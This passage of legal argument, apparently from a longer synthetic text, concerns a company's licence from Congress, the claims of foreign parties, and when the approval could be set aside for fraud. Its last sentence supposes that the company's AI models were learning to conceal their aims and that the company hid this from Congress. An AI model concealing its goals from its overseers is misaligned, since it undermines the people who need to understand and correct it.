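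Congress also has no power to waive the claims of someone in Bolivia. That person could ask for a debt or a share of the gain on the same terms as before, because the company could use its licence only to answer claims by Americans. The licence would settle the question of control more firmly, because it would say what the company may do and Congress could withdraw it. All this assumes that the company told the truth. Earl observed that courts set aside a will obtained by fraud. If the company had hidden from Congress that its models were learning to conceal their aims, the approval would be worthless and the case for forfeiture would be strongest.
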